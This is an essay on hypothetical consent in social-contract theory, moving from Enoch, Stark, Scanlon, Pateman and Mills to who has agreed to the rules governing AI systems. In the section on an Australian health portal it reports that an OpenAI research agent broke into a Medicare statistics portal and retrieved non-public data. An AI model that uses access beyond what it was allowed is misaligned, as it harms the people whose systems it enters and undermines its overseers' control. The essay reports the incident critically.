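In his own reply, he accepts the argument as far as step 4 but rejects the move to step 5. He compares the argument with one about science. Biological facts depend on chemical ones, which depend on physical ones, yet chemistry still explains things. A biological process may need a substance that dissolves in water, and several different physical structures may make a substance soluble. Solubility is then a better explanation of why the process works than the structure of the particular substance, because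 a substance with any of the other structures would have worked too.

A patient may sign a consent form because she fears death, loves her children, trusts doctors blindly or wants to finish a paper, but the surgeon usually needs to know only that she signed. If it is likewise permissible to treat an unconscious patient whenever she would have agreed, whatever her reason, then her hypothetical consent explains the permission better than any one of those reasons.

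This shows only that the Transitivity Argument has not ruled out that hypothetical consent matters. How well the reply works depends on what we imagine changing about the person. Enoch adapts a case from John Stuart Mill in which someone is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn her. We may hold her back because she would have changed her plans if she had known the bridge was unsafe, and her reasons for changing them do not matter. The claim that a citizen would accept the state if he were rational is different. On many views, being rational just means responding to good reasons, so the claim already assumes that there are good reasons to accept the state. Political theorists rely on this sort of claim more than doctors do, and the Transitivity Argument threatens it most.

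### Five patients

Enoch tests his view on five patients who need a blood transfusion to survive. Two are conscious and refuse, one because of a terror of needles and the other, a Christian Scientist, because their religion forbids the treatment in Enoch's example. Two more are unconscious, one with the same fear and the other with the same faith. The fifth is also unconscious but would happily have agreed.

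Enoch thinks doctors may treat the unconscious patient who would have agreed and the unconscious patient who is afraid of needles. He is less sure about the other three, but he is confident that treating either Christian Scientist is worse than treating the needle-fearing patient in the same condition.

Asking what each patient would have said does not explain this, because the unconscious anxious patient would have refused too. Asking what they would say if they were rational does not explain it either, since we can suppose that rationality would cure one of his fear and the other of her faith. Nor does asking how they would feel afterwards, because the Christian Scientist's religion might forbid her to accept blood and yet not make her sorry to have received it.

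In Enoch's view, the two patients differ in how deep their objections go. The anxious patient may wish he could be rid of his fear. The Christian Scientist identifies with her faith and wants it to guide what she does, so doctors who give her blood violate a commitment central to who she is. Enoch calls this concern **non-alienation**, meaning that a person's life should fit the commitments she regards as her own. Hypothetical consent can serve this concern, provided we imagine conditions that bring out those commitments and filter out desires she would rather not have.

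Her commitments now seem to explain the verdict, which makes the imagined consent superfluous again. Enoch tries to separate the two with a weak-willed Christian Scientist, who is sincerely devout but would have begged for the transfusion if he had been awake and afraid of dying. His deep commitments count against treating him, but his hypothetical consent counts in favour. Enoch suspects that this case differs from both a firm believer's and a non-believer's. If so, commitments and hypothetical consent both matter. But he admits that his intuitions are unclear, and says he hardly minds which of the two wins.

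The people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance do not know their own religions, so their choice cannot show that a rule fits any particular person's deepest beliefs. They do know that they may turn out to be devout, which gives them a good reason to protect freedom of conscience. That protection would make a believer safer, but she could still find other rules they chose deeply alien.

### Who has the last word

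Enoch's other concern is **sovereignty**, meaning a person's authority to decide certain matters for herself. He imagines asking for the salt at dinner and his daughter refusing to pass it because she worries about his health. No deep commitment of his depends on salty food, but it is his body, and if he insists, he should have the last word. This holds even if he would have decided differently after thinking harder about his blood pressure.

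He also mentions an example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, about a colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked but would resent your taking it without asking. Taking it without asking fits the colleague's wishes about the book but disregards his wish to be asked.

The two concerns explain most of Enoch's judgments about the patients:

| Patient | Does treatment override an actual decision? | Does it violate a deep commitment? |
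|---|---|---|
| Conscious, anxious | Yes | No |
| Conscious Christian Scientist | Yes | Yes |
| Unconscious, would have agreed | No | No |
| Unconscious, anxious | No | No |
| Unconscious Christian Scientist | No | Yes |

How much each concern matters depends on the setting. Enoch thinks sovereignty matters so much in sex that nothing about what a person would have wanted could justify overriding a refusal. He thinks it matters almost as much in politics. If two citizens are deadlocked and one coerces the other, Enoch thinks it absurd for the winner to add that the loser's liberty is unharmed because the policy fits the loser's deeper values. He grants that such a fit would count in the policy's favour. But a dictator whose laws suited everyone's deepest commitments would still be a dictator, because the people would have no say. Enoch concludes that hypothetical-consent accounts of legitimate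 political authority are "hopeless".

This seems right as a criticism of the dictator, but sovereignty over laws cannot be quite like sovereignty over salt. Enoch can decide how much salt he eats without deciding how much his daughter eats, but if they have to set one speed limit for the road outside, they cannot each have the final decision. At most, each can have a share in it, and a citizen who votes against a law and loses has had her share. Enoch's example therefore shows that people need some real say in their laws, but not that each of them must consent.

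### Stark's defence

Stark thinks Dworkin's objection is correct about coercion but that Rawls never needed to deny it. In her view, hypothetical consent shows which political principles are justified. Why people must comply with those principles, and why a state may force them to, have to be justified separately. The gardener was wrong to think an imagined agreement entitled him to collect money.

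She reads Rawls this way because he offers a separate ground for compliance. He thought obligations, in his strict sense, arise only from voluntary acts, so he denied that citizens in general have political obligations. Instead, he held that everyone has a natural duty to support and comply with just institutions that exist and apply to them. The duty is "natural" because, like the duty not to be cruel, it does not depend on anything a person has done.

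This still leaves Dworkin's complaint that the reasons for agreeing provide all the justification and the hypothetical agreement adds none. Stark answers it by distinguishing two readings of the original position. On the first, ideal choosers pick certain principles because the principles are just. Their choice is then a sign of justice, as a good doctor's choice of medicine for her own children is a sign that the medicine is good, and we could ignore the choosers and examine the principles. On the procedural reading, which Stark prefers, the principles are just because ideal choosers would pick them.

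The model for hypothetical agreement is what Rawls calls pure procedural justice, where there is no independent standard for the right result and a fair procedure makes its outcome fair. In a lottery, for example, nobody deserves to win, but whoever holds the winning ticket is entitled to the prize if the draw is honest. Stark thinks political principles need something similar because citizens disagree about religion and morality. A justification meant for everyone cannot start from one group's beliefs, but it can start from what people would choose under conditions fair to all of them.

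Stark mentions a difficulty in a footnote. Rawls says that a pure procedure makes its result fair only if people actually carry it out. For example, nobody can claim a prize from a lottery that was never held. Stark replies that the original position only represents such a procedure, and that the real procedure is our own reasoning about what the choosers would do. Anyone can actually carry out that reasoning alone, but it is then much less clear that it resembles a fair procedure among many people.

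The procedural reading has a good answer to one version of Dworkin's complaint. A person behind the veil chooses to protect the poor because she might be poor herself. That prudential motive does not make the principle just, so we cannot drop the choice and keep only her reasons. Her choice supports a claim about justice because she makes it under fair conditions. Dworkin could accept all this and ask what makes those conditions fair. As the dispute with Harsanyi showed, a small change in how the choosers treat probabilities can produce different principles. Whoever sets the conditions must therefore defend them on grounds other than the choosers' hypothetical agreement.

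### What Stark and Simmons have to concede

Much of the disagreement between Stark and Simmons is about words. Simmons separates justification from legitimacy, while Stark calls principles legitimate when they are justified but says that legitimacy in this sense gives a state no right to coerce anyone. In a note added after Simmons's article appeared, Stark says that they seem to share the worry that an authority's being justified may not be enough to give people a duty to obey it.

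They still differ about what can fill the gap. Simmons looks to the history of a state's dealings with each person. His example is Nozick's account of how a minimal state, one that only protects people and enforces their rights, could arise from a state of nature without violating anybody's rights. If Nozick was right, he answered the anarchist claim that every state must do wrong. But an invader could force an identical state on people who never wanted it. The imagined history shows that this kind of state can be acceptable, but it doesn't establish whether the invader's state has a right to rule the people it conquered.

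Stark looks instead to the natural duty of justice. Rawls's defense of that duty also relies on hypothetical consent, since he argues that people in the original position would choose it, but Stark thinks Dworkin's objection does not apply to moral principles. Nobody supposes that the duty not to torture binds only those who have agreed to it, so hypothetical consent can help explain such duties without being treated as actual consent.

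Simmons would deny that obeying a particular state is like refraining from torture. A torturer wrongs his victim whatever their past dealings, but whether a stranger may set my taxes does seem to depend on our past dealings, as does whether I owe a gardener money. Rawls's duty to support just institutions covers only those that "apply to us". If institutions apply to people merely because they are enforced where those people live, a conqueror's institutions apply to everyone he has conquered. Rawls therefore has to explain what else "apply" requires, and the original position does not provide that explanation.

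So Stark must concede that her defence leaves the right to enforce rules largely unexplained. She already concedes a related point. Nagel and Rawls both suggest that if everyone has sufficient reason to accept a society's principles, living under them comes as close as possible to being voluntary. Stark finds this somewhat misleading. If a patient refuses an operation she has excellent reasons to have and doctors operate anyway, she does not have it voluntarily. The same is true of someone forced to obey laws she has reason to accept.

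Simmons must accept that hypothetical consent can help show which states are worth having and supporting. His view also commits him to denying that a decent democracy has a greater right than a dictatorship to be obeyed by people who never accepted it. On either view, even if the benefits office proved that everyone would choose to pay the neediest claimants first, that would not show that the claimant has a duty to return her payments.

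### Principles nobody could reasonably reject

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed a version of contractualism based on what people could reasonably reject rather than what they would accept. According to Stark, he holds that an act is wrong if it would break any set of rules that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed and unforced general agreement. He uses rejection as the test because someone might accept a rule out of generosity, even though it burdens her badly and she could reasonably refuse it. The people in Scanlon's theory know who they are and what their circumstances are, but they want to find rules that they can justify to one another.

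In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon imagines that Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, where equipment has fallen on his arm and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, and the match has an hour left. Someone who added up everybody's pleasure and pain might leave Jones there if enough people were watching. Scanlon instead compares individuals' objections one at a time. Jones could reasonably reject a rule that left him in agony so that others could watch football. No single viewer has nearly as strong an objection to missing fifteen minutes of the match, however many viewers there are.

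Stark thinks this theory escapes Dworkin's objection, because Scanlon is explaining what makes acts wrong, not claiming that an imagined agreement allows anyone to enforce a rule. That answers the gardener example, but one might still think that the reasons for rejecting a rule explain the wrongness without any agreement. If Jones could reject the rule because of his pain, perhaps the pain is enough to explain why it is wrong to leave him.

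Scanlon has a fairly good reply. The pain alone does not settle what the rescuers should do, since the viewers would lose something too. With the test, we compare these losses by considering what each person could say to each of the others. Someone who adds up the viewers' losses instead will reach a different answer from the same facts, so the test makes a difference. It is less clear that the test needs the idea of agreement, because we could tell people to compare objections one by one without mentioning one. Scanlon would say that the idea of agreement explains why we should compare them that way, since we want to be able to justify ourselves to each person separately.

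Scanlon's test also depends heavily on judgments about which objections are reasonable. Hill (2001), in *Hypothetical Consent in Kantian Constructivism*, contrasts this with Kant's procedures, which seem meant to work without substantial assumptions about what people have reason to want. Scanlon's approach is more flexible, but two people who disagree about whether a burden is reasonable will not resolve their disagreement by asking whether someone could reasonably reject it.

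Nagel and other philosophers have applied the test to politics. Nagel thought this extension was natural, and proposed that a system is legitimate if no one could reasonably reject it as a basis for enforced conformity, whereas the original test concerned unforced agreement. Stark objects that this small change of wording matters a great deal, because explaining why people have reason to follow a rule does not explain why someone may force them to follow it.

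The television station shows why. Suppose its viewers could not reasonably reject a small levy to pay for safer equipment. That would not entitle the station, or a rival station, to start collecting the money. Levies of £2 and £3 might also both be beyond reasonable objection, just as tax rates of 10 and 20 per cent both passed Kant's test. Somebody needs the authority to choose one levy and collect it, and Scanlon's test can limit that choice but does not give anyone the authority to make it.

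### One chooser or many?

In *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1982), Sandel raised another doubt about imagined agreements by arguing that Rawls's parties do not really make one. People who bargain have to differ in some way, such as in what they own, want or know. Rawls's veil removes every difference that could affect the choice. His parties are equally rational, have the same information and respond to the same arguments, so they have nothing to bargain about and all reach the same conclusion.

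Rawls had said much of this himself in *A Theory of Justice*, where he wrote that the parties have no basis for bargaining in the usual sense, and that we can view their choice as that of one person selected at random. He considered this a merit of the veil of ignorance, but it weakens his claim to belong to the tradition of Locke, for whom a contract was an agreement among separate people who could refuse.

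Defenders of Rawls can argue that the parties' choice resembles an agreement in one respect. The parties choose once and for all, and must choose principles they could keep in good faith however things turned out. Rawls calls the difficulty of doing so the strains of commitment. A lone gambler might accept a small chance of slavery for a large chance of wealth, but she could not honestly promise others that she would accept her own enslavement. This gives the parties a reason to reject some gambles that a single chooser might take. But it does not restore any real differences between them, and one person could presumably work out alone what she could honestly promise.

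Sandel's objection is most serious for the procedural reading. A fair procedure usually protects people by letting them speak up for interests that others have overlooked. If one imagined person stands in for everyone, she can consider only the interests that the theorist remembered to give her. For example, Rawls's "heads of families" might overlook injustice at home.

### The people the contract left out

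The British political theorist Carole Pateman argued in *The Sexual Contract* (1988) that the classic story of the social contract concealed a second agreement, a sexual contract, which gave men as a group authority over women. The classic theorists described free and equal individuals who agreed to create political authority, but those individuals were men. Locke, for example, attacked Filmer for deriving the power of kings from the power of fathers, yet he left husbands in charge of their wives. He wrote that when a husband and wife disagree, someone has to decide, and the decision naturally falls to the man as "the abler and the stronger".

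She noticed a contradiction in how these theorists treated marriage. Most of them thought women lacked the natural freedom or ability to take part in the original contract, yet treated them as able to consent to a marriage contract that put them under a husband's authority. In English law, marriage long deprived a wife of most of her separate legal existence, including control over her property.

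In *The Racial Contract* (1997), the Jamaican philosopher Charles Mills made a parallel argument about race. He thought the modern world was best described as an agreement among white people to count one another as full persons and everyone else as less. No one signed it on a single day, but Mills held that it was far more real than Locke's contract or Rawls's. He pointed to conquest, colonial rule, slavery and segregation, which their supporters wrote into laws and defended in books. He also thought the agreement affected what white people knew, because it gave them reasons not to notice how they had gained their advantages.

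These are partly claims about history, and someone could accept them and still include everyone in the imagined contract. Hill responds this way to Kant's exclusion of women. He thinks enlightened women and men would surely not make women second-class citizens if they chose without regard to gender. The idea of a contract can therefore be used to correct the prejudices of its proposer.

Mills thought that including everyone was necessary but not enough, because Rawls had made his choosers ignorant of the wrong things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Further Topics on the Original Position* explains that the parties assume the members of their society will strictly comply with the principles they choose. They are designing a just society from scratch, and principles for a society without racial oppression give no guidance on what to do in one that has had centuries of it. Rawls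 also wrote very little about race. A rule that treats everyone alike from now on could leave one family with the land its ancestors took and another with nothing.

Mills still defended a form of contract theory. In *Contract and Domination* (2007), written with Pateman, he proposed a revised original position. His choosers know that racial domination has shaped their society and its distribution of wealth, safety and respect, but they do not know their own race. Each must consider that she may turn out to be black in a country built largely to the advantage of white people. Mills argued that such choosers would insist on principles for repairing the injustice, including reparations.

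Dworkin's objection does little to weaken this argument, since Mills did not claim that white citizens have secretly promised to pay. He used the veil in a way Dworkin thought proper, to draw attention to reasons that people tend to ignore when it is in their interest to do so. As in the poker game, the person who objects may be the one with the winning cards. The argument still faces the problem about probabilities, since Harsanyi's rule would do less than maximin for an oppressed minority. It also does not show which government may collect reparations, or from whom.

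Pateman doubted that contract theory was worth rescuing. Besides objecting that the original agreement left women out, she thought that contracts about people's own bodies and labour, such as marriage and employment contracts, typically exchange obedience for protection or pay, and that calling them free agreements makes the resulting subordination look legitimate. Bringing women into the contract as equals would not remove this second objection, because an equal can also sign away her right to decide what she does all day. Mills could answer that people choosing rules behind the veil would limit what employers and husbands may demand, for fear of ending up in such a position. But that protection would depend on the veil, whereas Pateman wanted women and workers to have the power to demand it themselves.

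## Who has agreed to the rules that govern AI systems?

Pateman and Mills asked who wrote the social contract and whom its writers left out. These questions are easier to answer about the rules for AI systems, because the people who wrote those rules are alive and mostly known. In late 2026, the rules consist of laws, agreements between governments and companies, and documents in which developers describe how their models should behave.

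### Laws, an accord and two company documents

The European Union's AI Act is among the broadest AI laws. The European Commission drafted it, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted it in 2024. The same institutions can amend it. EU citizens elect the Parliament and their national governments, so they had a small share in the decision. A company in California could lobby but had no vote, and it must comply if it sells its system in the EU.

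President Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's new term for AI.) The companies agreed to monitor their most advanced models during training and use, and to make sure the models do not hack into other systems. An internal team is to check that these controls work, an outside auditor is to assess them, and an independent committee of each company's board is to oversee the arrangement.

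The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, notes that it establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor.

The first follow-up came on 3 December, two months after the accord, when members of the administration's AI task force met the companies. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by that date.

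Trump may be right that the accord is morally binding on the six companies, because they expressly consented to it. But Congress did not vote on it, and the signatories can rewrite or abandon it without asking anyone else. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes text in which the signatories speak of developing technology in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public". In this wording, the public are people whose trust the companies hope to win, rather than a party to the agreement.

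The developers' own documents more directly affect what users see. Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow what it calls a constitution, which describes the values and conduct it wants from them. Amanda Askell, a philosopher on its staff, wrote most of the version published in January 2026, with help from several colleagues. OpenAI's staff wrote a similar document, the Model Spec, for the models behind ChatGPT. First published in 2024, it gives OpenAI's own rules the most authority, followed by the instructions of businesses that build products on its models, and then those of users.

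Each company can change its document at any time, within the law, and both have done so. Both have asked outsiders for their opinions but decided themselves which suggestions to adopt. If the benefits office put a chatbot built on Claude on its website, a claimant who used it would get answers shaped by the rules of Anthropic, the vendor and the office, without having accepted any of those rules.

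### What paying users accept

Someone who pays for a chatbot has at least clicked to accept its terms of service. Those terms mainly cover what she may do with the product, what the company may do with her data and who is liable if something goes wrong. The constitution and the Model Spec are not contracts with her, even though they do more to determine how the chatbot treats her.

It is doubtful how far users have agreed to the terms they accept. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) asked 543 American undergraduates to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Its privacy policy would have taken about half an hour to read at a normal speed, and its terms of service about a quarter of an hour. When signing up, 74 per cent of the students chose a quick option that skipped the privacy policy, and the rest spent an average of 73 seconds on it.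 All the students saw the terms of service, and they spent an average of 51 seconds reading them.

Ninety-seven per cent of the students agreed to the privacy policy and 93 per cent to the terms. The researchers had put a clause in the terms that required users to hand over their first-born child as payment, and another that let NameDrop share their data with employers and the US National Security Agency. Judging by the concerns they reported, 98 per cent of the students had missed these clauses.

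Students who join an unknown website for a study have little at stake, and a few may have noticed the clause about the child and taken it for a joke. People about to pay for a service or give it their medical history may read more carefully. But when Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch later ran a similar study with 500 adults aged fifty and over, many of them ignored the policies too.

In *Clicking Through Consent* (2018), the American law professor R. George Wright observes that reading a standard contract is practically pointless because the customer cannot negotiate. American courts have disagreed about whether a click counts as consent. In 2011, a federal court in California found that Facebook's users had not consented, because the agreement they clicked on was so broad and complex. In 2017, a federal court in Illinois found that a click was sufficient consent to the spread of the plaintiff's name.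 Wright concludes that courts should rely less on consent and focus more on people's basic interests.

This conclusion is too sweeping for a user who has chosen a service, knows its price and can cancel next month, because she has clearly agreed to something. In 1960 the American legal scholar Karl Llewellyn suggested that a person who signs a standard form agrees to the few terms she has actually considered and to the general type of deal, and gives blanket assent to any other terms that are not unreasonable or indecent. That seems about right for terms of service, and it explains why she owes the monthly fee but isn't bound by an outrageous term she never read. However, her agreement doesn't determine which terms are reasonable, so someone still has to decide that.

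In August 2025 Anthropic began asking people with personal Claude accounts whether it could train its models on their conversations. The request met several of Simmons's conditions for tacit consent, since users were notified, had a deadline to answer, and could easily refuse. But the switch that gave permission was on by default, below a large button for accepting the new terms. A user who pressed the button to get back to work might not have known that she had also agreed to the training.

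### The claimant's silence

The benefits claimant is not the AI company's customer and never saw its terms. If she agreed to the ranking at all, she did so only by applying for support and not objecting. The table compares what the office did with what it would have had to do for her silence to count as consent.

| Condition | What the office did | What it would have needed to do |
|---|---|---|
| She knows that she faces a choice | Told her nothing about the ranking | Write to her about the ranking and say that it would treat silence as agreement |
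| She has time to object and knows how | Set no period and named no contact | Allow, say, 28 days and give a telephone number |
| She knows when the period ends | Gave no date | Print the date in the letter |
| Objecting is easy | Offered no way to object | Accept a short call, and help people who could not manage one |
| Objecting does her no extreme harm | Left her only the option of withdrawing her claim | Have a caseworker assess her claim just as quickly |

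The office could meet the first four conditions for little more than the cost of posting a letter. The last is much harder to meet. If the caseworkers have a backlog of eight months, a claimant with no other income cannot wait that long, so she cannot realistically object, however clear the letter is. And since the office has too little money for everyone, a claimant who refused the machine's assessment would still be competing with other claimants, because the caseworker would have to decide whether her claim came before or after those the machine had ranked.

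EU law gives people in her position some protection that does not depend on their consent. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, people generally have a right not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. But national law can authorise such decisions if it includes suitable safeguards, so a legislature could let the office rank her by machine without her consent.

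### People whose data trained the models

Developers train their models on enormous amounts of text and images, including personal information about people who may never use the product. The GDPR requires a company to have a legal basis for using such data. Consent is one basis, and "legitimate interests" is another. A company can rely on legitimate interests if it has a lawful aim, needs the data to achieve it, and does not override people's own interests and rights. People can object to this use for reasons specific to their situation, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue.

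Meta relied on this basis when it announced that it would train its AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram in the EU, starting on 27 May 2025. A German consumer organisation asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction, which the court refused four days before the training was due to start. The court found that Meta had a legitimate aim and no equally effective way of achieving it that would intrude less on its users. It also took into account that the posts were already public and that users could keep theirs out by filling in an objection form or making them private.

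This was a provisional assessment in urgent proceedings, and it does not bind courts in other countries. But European data protection authorities had also said in December 2024 that legitimate interests could justify training AI on personal data in some cases. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing this into the GDPR, together with an unconditional right to object. Until that becomes law, companies have to pass the existing balancing test.

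EU law does not treat a Facebook user who ignored Meta's notice as having tacitly consented, even though she had a warning, a form and a date, which is more than most residents get from their state. Under the GDPR, silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count as consent. Meta did not need her consent, because legitimate interests are an alternative legal basis. The right to object gives her some control over a practice that the law permits without her consent.

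That control has gaps. A person without an account will probably not receive a notice if a friend posts about her illness. Someone who objects after training has finished cannot easily remove what the model has learned from her posts.

Australia has taken a stricter position on creative work. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese has published a statement that no company should use Australian creative works to train AI without the artist's control. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, his government refused OpenAI and Anthropic exemptions from copyright law and told them to negotiate licences. A licence is actual consent, and the artist can ask for money. But licensing helps only people who own something a developer wants to license, and a novelist is in a much better position to bargain than someone who once described her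 symptoms on a public forum.

### An Australian health portal

In June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI had set to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, had already failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It retrieved both public and non-public data from the portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to the Australian parliament, dates the breach to the early morning of 19 June. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

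OpenAI discovered what had happened in August, while reviewing billions of old training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff noticed the email about a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026), the government called the incident unacceptable and the company's disclosure inadequate. In October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee that the company's response had not been good enough. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report such breaches, and acknowledged that reporting was voluntary for now.

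On 10 November Albanese accepted all the recommendations of an official review. The Standard reports that he promised mandatory reporting and a regulator able to impose large penalties, in legislation planned for 2027. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes, however, that the review recommends that officials consider reporting requirements and does not itself create a duty to report.

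It is less clear whether the intrusion was already illegal. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties after Medicare* states that the agent broke no current law. But it also reports that the police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so the lack of an investigation does not show that no crime occurred.

Locke held that a foreigner accepts a country's laws by travelling on its roads. The Australians whose health system the agent entered had not done even that much to accept OpenAI's rules. Many of them had presumably never used its products, and they had no part in deciding how it would train or supervise its agents. Three months later, OpenAI and the other signatories of the White House accord promised to stop their models from hacking into other systems. Australians will benefit if the signatories keep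 this promise, but they are not a party to the accord and cannot enforce it.

### People not yet born

Future people cannot consent to rules made now, and Locke and Kant both denied that earlier generations could simply bind later ones. This matters more for decisions that cannot be undone than for rules that are easy to change. Anthropic could rewrite its constitution next year, and a parliament elected in 2050 could repeal any AI law passed today. But if a company publishes the full set of numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can copy them and run the model without the company's help. A later government could ban the model's use but could hardly recover every copy, so the company would also be deciding for future people who could never reverse its decision.

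### Consent through a legislature

A follower of Locke could reply that nobody has to ask all these people one by one, because anyone who has joined a political society has already accepted majority rule. If the voters' representatives pass an AI law, the voters have consented to it, including those on the losing side. The legislature can appoint officials to work out the details, and it can also have companies write their own rules because it thinks they know their products best. On this view, the claimant could be obliged to accept a ranking she had never heard of, just as she is bound by thousands of regulations she has never read.

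This reply assumes that she consented to join in the first place, which few people have done. If she did, the argument works quite well for an EU citizen and the AI Act, or for a claimant and a statute on who is entitled to disability support. Wright objects that people vote for many reasons, sometimes just to express a mood, so it is hard to know what they have agreed to. Surely few people have ever chosen a candidate for her views on how to rank disability claims. A Lockean can answer that voters do not have to agree to each law.

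The argument is weaker when the legislature delegates the decision. If the statute requires only that the neediest come first, and the vendor decides to deduct ten points for a missed appointment, no one the claimant helped elect has considered that rule. Locke's ban on giving away the power to make laws counts against this arrangement, but the office could fix much of the problem by setting the points itself, publishing them and answering to the legislature for them.

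It is also doubtful that a legislature that does nothing has authorised companies to make their own rules. It may have chosen to leave them alone, but it may just as well have been deadlocked or not have understood the technology. The White House accord is slightly more connected to voters, but only because they elected one of its seven signatories.

A Lockean might say that the companies do not need the voters' authority to set rules for their own models, just as a householder does not need it to set rules for guests. The comparison fits users who can easily leave. It does not fit the claimant, because the office used the model in a decision about her income, or the Australians, because the agent came to them uninvited.

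The argument fails across national borders. Australians do not elect the US Congress, so Americans' votes cannot count as Australians' consent. Australia's parliament can make rules for what AI companies do in Australia, and the promised legislation would give Australian voters some say in how companies report and control their agents, but much less say in how a company in San Francisco trains them.

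### Is there a legitimacy gap in every theory?

*AI and the Social Contract* (Chung and Schiff, 2025) compares AI governance with the theories of Hobbes, Locke, Rousseau, Rawls and Nozick. For each philosopher, it considers three kinds of consent (explicit, tacit and hypothetical) and three kinds of legitimacy. Procedural legitimacy depends on following established rules, moral-substantive legitimacy on meeting standards such as fairness or the protection of rights, and recognitional legitimacy on whether the people subject to an authority accept its right to govern. The paper concludes that AI governance has a "legitimacy gap" under all five theories, that the gap comes from how AI systems are designed and controlled, and that modest improvements in procedure cannot close it.

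Their case is strongest for Locke and Rousseau. Locke made tacit consent depend on being able to leave, and they point out that people who need automated systems to file their taxes, prove their identity or claim welfare cannot leave. Rousseau wanted citizens to make their own laws, which is impossible if they do not know what the rules are or that anyone is making them.

The case is much weaker for Hobbes and Nozick. Hobbes thought a ruler who keeps the peace has all the authority he needs, and Chung and Schiff themselves say a Hobbesian government could defend AI policing tools simply for reducing crime, even if they singled out certain communities. They also criticise Nozick because he says little about collective harms that violate nobody's rights. These are reasons to think Hobbes and Nozick asked too little of those in power, but they don't show that AI governance fails the two philosophers'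 own standards, as a gap in all five traditions would require.

Chung and Schiff also treat legitimacy partly as a matter of belief. They want governments to use surveys and public audits to measure whether affected communities think an AI system is fair and accountable. The results would be useful, but they would measure public acceptance rather than anyone's right to make the rules.

Most of this gap in consent predates AI. Hume argued that hardly anyone consents to their government, and long before officials used computers, citizens had little idea how they reached decisions. If a caseworker had privately decided to mark down everyone who missed an appointment, the claimant would have had no more say than if software had applied the same rule. The newer difficulty is that a private company, often in another country, can write such a rule once and have it applied to millions of people.

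Chung and Schiff propose combining the five theories. From Hobbes they take a clearly named authority responsible for each system, from Locke the power to reverse decisions that affect people's rights, from Rousseau citizens' assemblies, from Rawls tests for unfair results, and from Nozick a practical alternative for anyone who does not want to deal with the system. Most of these are good ideas, but the theories behind them conflict. Nozick rejected Rawls's principles of distribution, so he would not accept a duty to adjust a system's results until they satisfied those principles. A government that adopts the whole list will have to choose between the theories whenever they conflict.

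Some of the proposals also use "consent" too loosely. Chung and Schiff suggest that tax systems using AI have "deliberative opt-in windows", in which citizens could review and challenge new rules before they took effect. This would let people spot mistakes and object to unfair rules. But a taxpayer who still objected to a rule when the window closed would have to pay anyway, so she would not have consented to it, even though she had been consulted.

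## Can developers justify AI rules by what people would accept?

A developer cannot ask everyone about every rule its models follow, and people would disagree if it did. Some developers and researchers therefore appeal to what people would or could accept. Anthropic's constitution, for example, encourages Claude to act in ways that a wide range of people could reasonably accept, and mentions the veil of ignorance among the ideals that may help. Dworkin's objection applies here too, since an imagined agreement about AI does not bind people. But researchers have gone further than Rawls in testing what people would choose. Some have put real people behind a kind of veil, and others have used language models, the systems behind chatbots, to simulate an agreement.

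### Fair principles rather than the true morality

Much of this work starts from Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, asks how to choose the values that guide AI systems. He argues that designers should not try to discover the one true moral theory and program it into machines.

Gabriel thinks it very unlikely that any existing moral theory contains the whole truth, because each of the main Western theories either gives answers that seem plainly wrong in some cases or leaves too much undecided. Even a designer who found the true theory could not expect to persuade everyone else by evidence and argument, since reasonable people disagree about how to live. If she built it into a powerful system anyway, she would be imposing it on people who reject it. So Gabriel looks for a fair way to choose principles that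 people with different values could all live under.

Gabriel considers three ways to do this. Designers could use principles that different moral traditions already share, such as human rights. But the rights with the widest support mostly forbid harm and give little guidance on what a system should do. Designers could also ask what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance. He expects them to choose safe systems and, more tentatively, to want human control and to oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. Finally, designers could combine people's actual views through voting and discussion, although no voting rule satisfies every reasonable requirement.

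Appealing to what people would accept makes moral disagreement more manageable but doesn't end it. Rawls and Harsanyi both imagined people choosing principles without knowing their own position in society, but they disagreed about which principles those people would choose. Philosophers also dispute whether Rawls's principles apply to private companies. According to *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, some think the principles cover only institutions that can legally coerce people.

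Citing Simmons, Gabriel says that a democratic process can show that people have actually endorsed a principle, and that this endorsement makes the principle binding in a way that a good justification does not. He does not claim that a hypothetical choice gives anyone authority. He thinks less powerful systems may not need actual endorsement, but systems making decisions for a whole country may.

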